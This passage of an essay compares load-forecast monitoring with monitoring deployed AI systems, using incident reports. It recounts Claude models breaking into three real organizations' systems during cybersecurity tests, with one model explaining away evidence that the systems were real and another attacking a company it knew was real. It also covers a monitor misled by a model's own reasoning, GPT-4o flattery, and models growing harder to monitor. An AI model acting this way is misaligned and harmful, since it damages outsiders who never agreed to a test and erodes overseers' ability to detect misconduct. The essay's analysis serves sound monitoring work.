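Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests from 2026 in which the models had not changed but their situation differed from the one the testers had described. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, the machines were online, and Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems.

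On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. That disclosure, rather than an alarm, prompted Anthropic to start searching its records on July 23, much as the Italian lockdown had put American grid operators on guard. Anthropic also stopped all such tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It told the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

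Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. One model, Claude Mythos 5, took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the setting was staged. Its training data presumably came from before then. If so, it distrusted a correct date because its information was out of date, and this is the closest any of these cases comes to an old load model being applied to new demand.

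By September that explanation looked too generous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased toward treating the real internet as simulated. The evidence for bias came from rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 record. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but acted in much the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the individual results without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognize a real system.

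The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated attacking it as part of the exercise. A research model stopped after identifying the systems it had reached as real, though in most reruns it carried on.

All of these models had been told to attack something and ran without the released products' safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not hold outside a simulation, because every harmful action by the newer models followed a statement, correct in this case, that the setting was simulated.

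The table lists the same four types of date for each case as for the grid operators. A dash means the published accounts give no date.

| Case | Change began | Someone noticed | Someone understood it | Good again | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prime numbers | Between the March and June 2023 versions | By July 2023 | Partly, by July 2023 | – | Outside researchers |
| GPT-4o, flattery | April 24, 2025 | By April 27 | Early assessment, May 2 | About April 29 | Users and OpenAI staff |
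| Claude, server faults | August 5 and 25–26, 2025 | Complaints jumped August 29 | By September 12 | September 2–18, in stages | Users |
| Claude Code | March 4, March 26 and April 16, 2026 | Early March, for the first change | More than a week's work for the second; by April 20 for the third | April 7, 10 and 20 | Users |
| Claude, cybersecurity tests | January and April 2026 | July 23–24 and August | First account July 30, revised in September | Tests stopped July 23; behavior only partly improved | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |

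The time taken to notice a fault seems to have depended on how many people could see it. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached everyone who used the default model, and OpenAI noticed in three days. The first server fault affected under 1% of requests to one model and ran for more than three weeks. In the cybersecurity tests, the people affected did not know anything had happened, and the delays were about three and seven months.

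These companies chose which failures to write up, so the table can't show how common such faults are. Problems that users never noticed are probably missing from it.

The model and the world can also change at the same time. In its account of the flattery, OpenAI mentions that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. An agreeable model does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop a treatment than to someone planning a menu, so the new use made the bad update worse.

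### What load forecasters had

Load forecasting is easy to monitor because the actual load is known within hours or days, a single number can score the forecast, and a simple benchmark exists. Large shifts in demand also have publicly known causes, such as lockdowns, and errors have consequences that the operator has to explain. AI assistants only partly meet these conditions, and agents, which carry out tasks on their own, meet fewer of them.

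A programmer who asks for a function can run it within a minute and see whether it works. Advice on a rash or a quarrel may take months to prove good or bad, and the provider will probably never learn which. Users react quickly, but the GPT-4o update shows that their reactions can be a poor guide to quality. With agents, the harm may fall on someone outside the conversation. PJM can detect a bad forecast from its own meters, but the organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins, so they had no reason to report them to Anthropic.

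No single measure summarizes the performance of a deployed AI system the way MAPE does for a load forecast. *ChatLog* used 21 benchmarks, none of which measured flattery. On the prime-number task, GPT-4's accuracy fell while GPT-3.5's rose, so an average of the two would have hidden much of both changes. Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. If each of 50 measures gives a false alarm on 1% of days, someone has to investigate one about every other day. Averages can hide errors in load forecasting too, as daily averages did with the 7 a.m. error on Long Island, but the forecasters there had only 24 hours of the day to check.

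A provider can use the previous version of its model as a simple benchmark, much as a load forecaster uses a persistence forecast. OpenAI could return to a previous version within a day or so. Comparing a new version with the old one helps only if the score is trustworthy. In April 2025, the new version scored better on OpenAI's measures.

The cause of an AI failure is rarely public. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so people used a different model without knowing that anything had changed. But a provider has an advantage over any grid operator, because it makes most of the changes itself and can log the hour of each one. Statistical methods from the 1980s let forecasters widen a model's uncertainty on a date when they expected a change. A provider could do the same with every release and watch more closely for a few days. In August 2025 Anthropic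 had the dates of its changes and the complaints from users, but no good way to connect them. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to that day's server change.

Grid operators mostly pass the cost of bad forecasts on to customers, though they also have to explain those forecasts to regulators and committees. A poor answer from an AI system wastes the user's time, and it hurts the provider later if people leave. Anthropic reset its subscribers' usage limits after the Claude Code faults, which was modest compensation. In the cybersecurity incidents, the harm fell on outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test.

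Monitoring is easier for models with narrow uses. A model that sorts invoices or transcribes calls has one task, and a clerk can check a sample of its output the same day. Most of what load forecasters learned about CUSUM thresholds and retraining applies to these models with little change. It applies poorly to general assistants, which do many different tasks and have no clerk to check their output.

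### Which monitors carry over

The monitoring method that carries over best from load forecasting to AI systems is to ask the model the same set of questions every day. This reverses the backcast, which keeps the model fixed. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the score must come from the model now in service, its software or chance.

Page's 1954 cumulative sum (CUSUM) is simpler to apply to such scores than to load errors, because a fixed question set has no seasons and the correlation from day to day should be small if the model draws its answers afresh each time. If 200 questions have a normal pass rate of 84%, the daily score has a standard deviation of at most about 2.6 points. A fall to 51% would be obvious on the first day. A fall of three points is about 1.2 standard deviations, too small to trust on any one day, but a CUSUM with the usual settings would detect it in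 about eight days.

But a replay can reveal only the faults its questions trigger, and it has to run through the same software that customers use. A replay that started a new session for each question would have missed the Claude Code fault of March 26, which appeared only after an hour's pause. One run on test servers could have missed the routing fault of August 2025. Anthropic's remedy in 2025 was to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, and in 2026 it said that more of its staff would also use the same build as the public. The questions also go out of date, since a set written before people asked chatbots for personal advice would have contained little that could reveal flattery.

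Graded samples of real conversations cover new uses as they appear and restore some of the detection power that monitors lack without outcome data. They are expensive, and a person or another model has to read private conversations. Conversations that users report are easier to obtain but biased, because people report what annoys them and rarely report being flattered. Zhang and colleagues' method, which adds a second model's judgments to a random sample that people have checked, would suit this problem.

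A provider can keep the previous version in service for a small random share of users, which gives a comparison that remains useful when people's questions change. If users ask more homework questions in September, both versions receive them, and the gap between their scores should change less than either score. The provider has to pay to run both models, and it should score them on something other than the signal used in training.

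A monitor can also miss a fault by averaging over too large a group. The routing fault would have stood out in answers from particular servers long before it showed in the average. Separate alarms for each type of use, kind of computer, session length and product do what hourly alarms did in 2020, and they multiply false alarms in the same way. It seems sensible to start with the divisions along which the provider itself makes changes, since its own mistakes will show there.

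A single occurrence is enough to reveal some faults, such as a Thai character in an English answer or internet contact from a test machine that should have none. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it releases software. It also found that its new live monitors, which stop an agent's action before it takes effect, reliably catch the behavior seen in the cybersecurity incidents. Load forecasting has no equivalent, because nobody can tell that tomorrow's forecast is wrong by looking at it.

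Monitors that rely on a model's own account of its situation are weaker. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A fresh copy of the model did better when shown the same results without the history. Its role is like that of a frozen load model run beside one that adapts. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening in the models it tests before release.

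### If the inputs never stand still

A skeptic could object that electricity load is too stable to be a good guide to monitoring AI systems. Load follows daily and yearly cycles, and interruptions like a lockdown are rare. What people ask an AI system changes every week, with the news, the school calendar and each new feature. On this view, a drift alarm would go off constantly and correctly, so it would give operators hardly any information.

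The objection is correct for monitors of inputs, and larger samples make the problem worse. With 30 readings in each sample, the test that compares two distributions raised an alarm only when the gap was at least about 0.45. With a million prompts in each sample, a gap of about 0.0025 is enough, so the alarm goes off if the share of prompts longer than some length moves from 20% to 20.3%. Alarms will occur on most days, and nearly all of them will be meaningless.

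Load forecasters avoid false alarms from seasonal temperatures by monitoring errors instead of inputs. The nearest equivalents for AI are grading samples of answers and replaying fixed questions, which do not change with the news. A tolerance for small changes, like the one in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, removes most of the remaining false alarms. Input alarms may still help in deciding where to grade next. A jump in medical questions, for example, is a good reason to read more medical answers, even though the jump itself is not a fault.

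After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This flagged 9.2 million records, nearly 2% of the total. Claude then read the flagged records and found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. A flag on its own was therefore very weak evidence of a serious incident, but the search was still worth doing because Claude could review all 9.2 million flagged records, which few human teams could do.

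The objection still partly holds for new uses. Many people were asking for personal advice before anyone had written down what a good answer looked like, so there was no score to monitor for drift. Complaints filled that gap in 2025 and 2026, but they are noisy because they rise with the number of users and probably with news of other people's complaints. Neither company's accounts give a normal rate of complaints or bad answers, so outsiders cannot work out how large a fault would have had to be to stand out.

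### Rules and guidance

Official guidance does not yet specify what to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) in March 2026. The report sorts what NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation learned from three workshops in 2025 and a literature review into gaps, barriers and open questions. It includes repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. A news brief, *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026), lists the report's six categories as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The faults in Claude's servers would probably count under operations and the flattery under human factors.

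Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems*, a legal commentary on the report, concludes that there are no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes for monitoring AI in use. Electricity forecasters have long had most of these, such as PJM's 3% target and its monthly error reviews.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to keep collecting and analyzing data on how the systems perform after release. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The monitoring requirement will therefore have little practical effect before then.

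Wide use alone does not make a general assistant high-risk under the Act, so that duty would not cover most of the failures described above. Where it does apply, its effect will depend largely on what providers choose to measure. OpenAI was monitoring GPT-4o before and after the April 2025 launch, and an inspector could have approved a plan based on user satisfaction, just as OpenAI's own review did.
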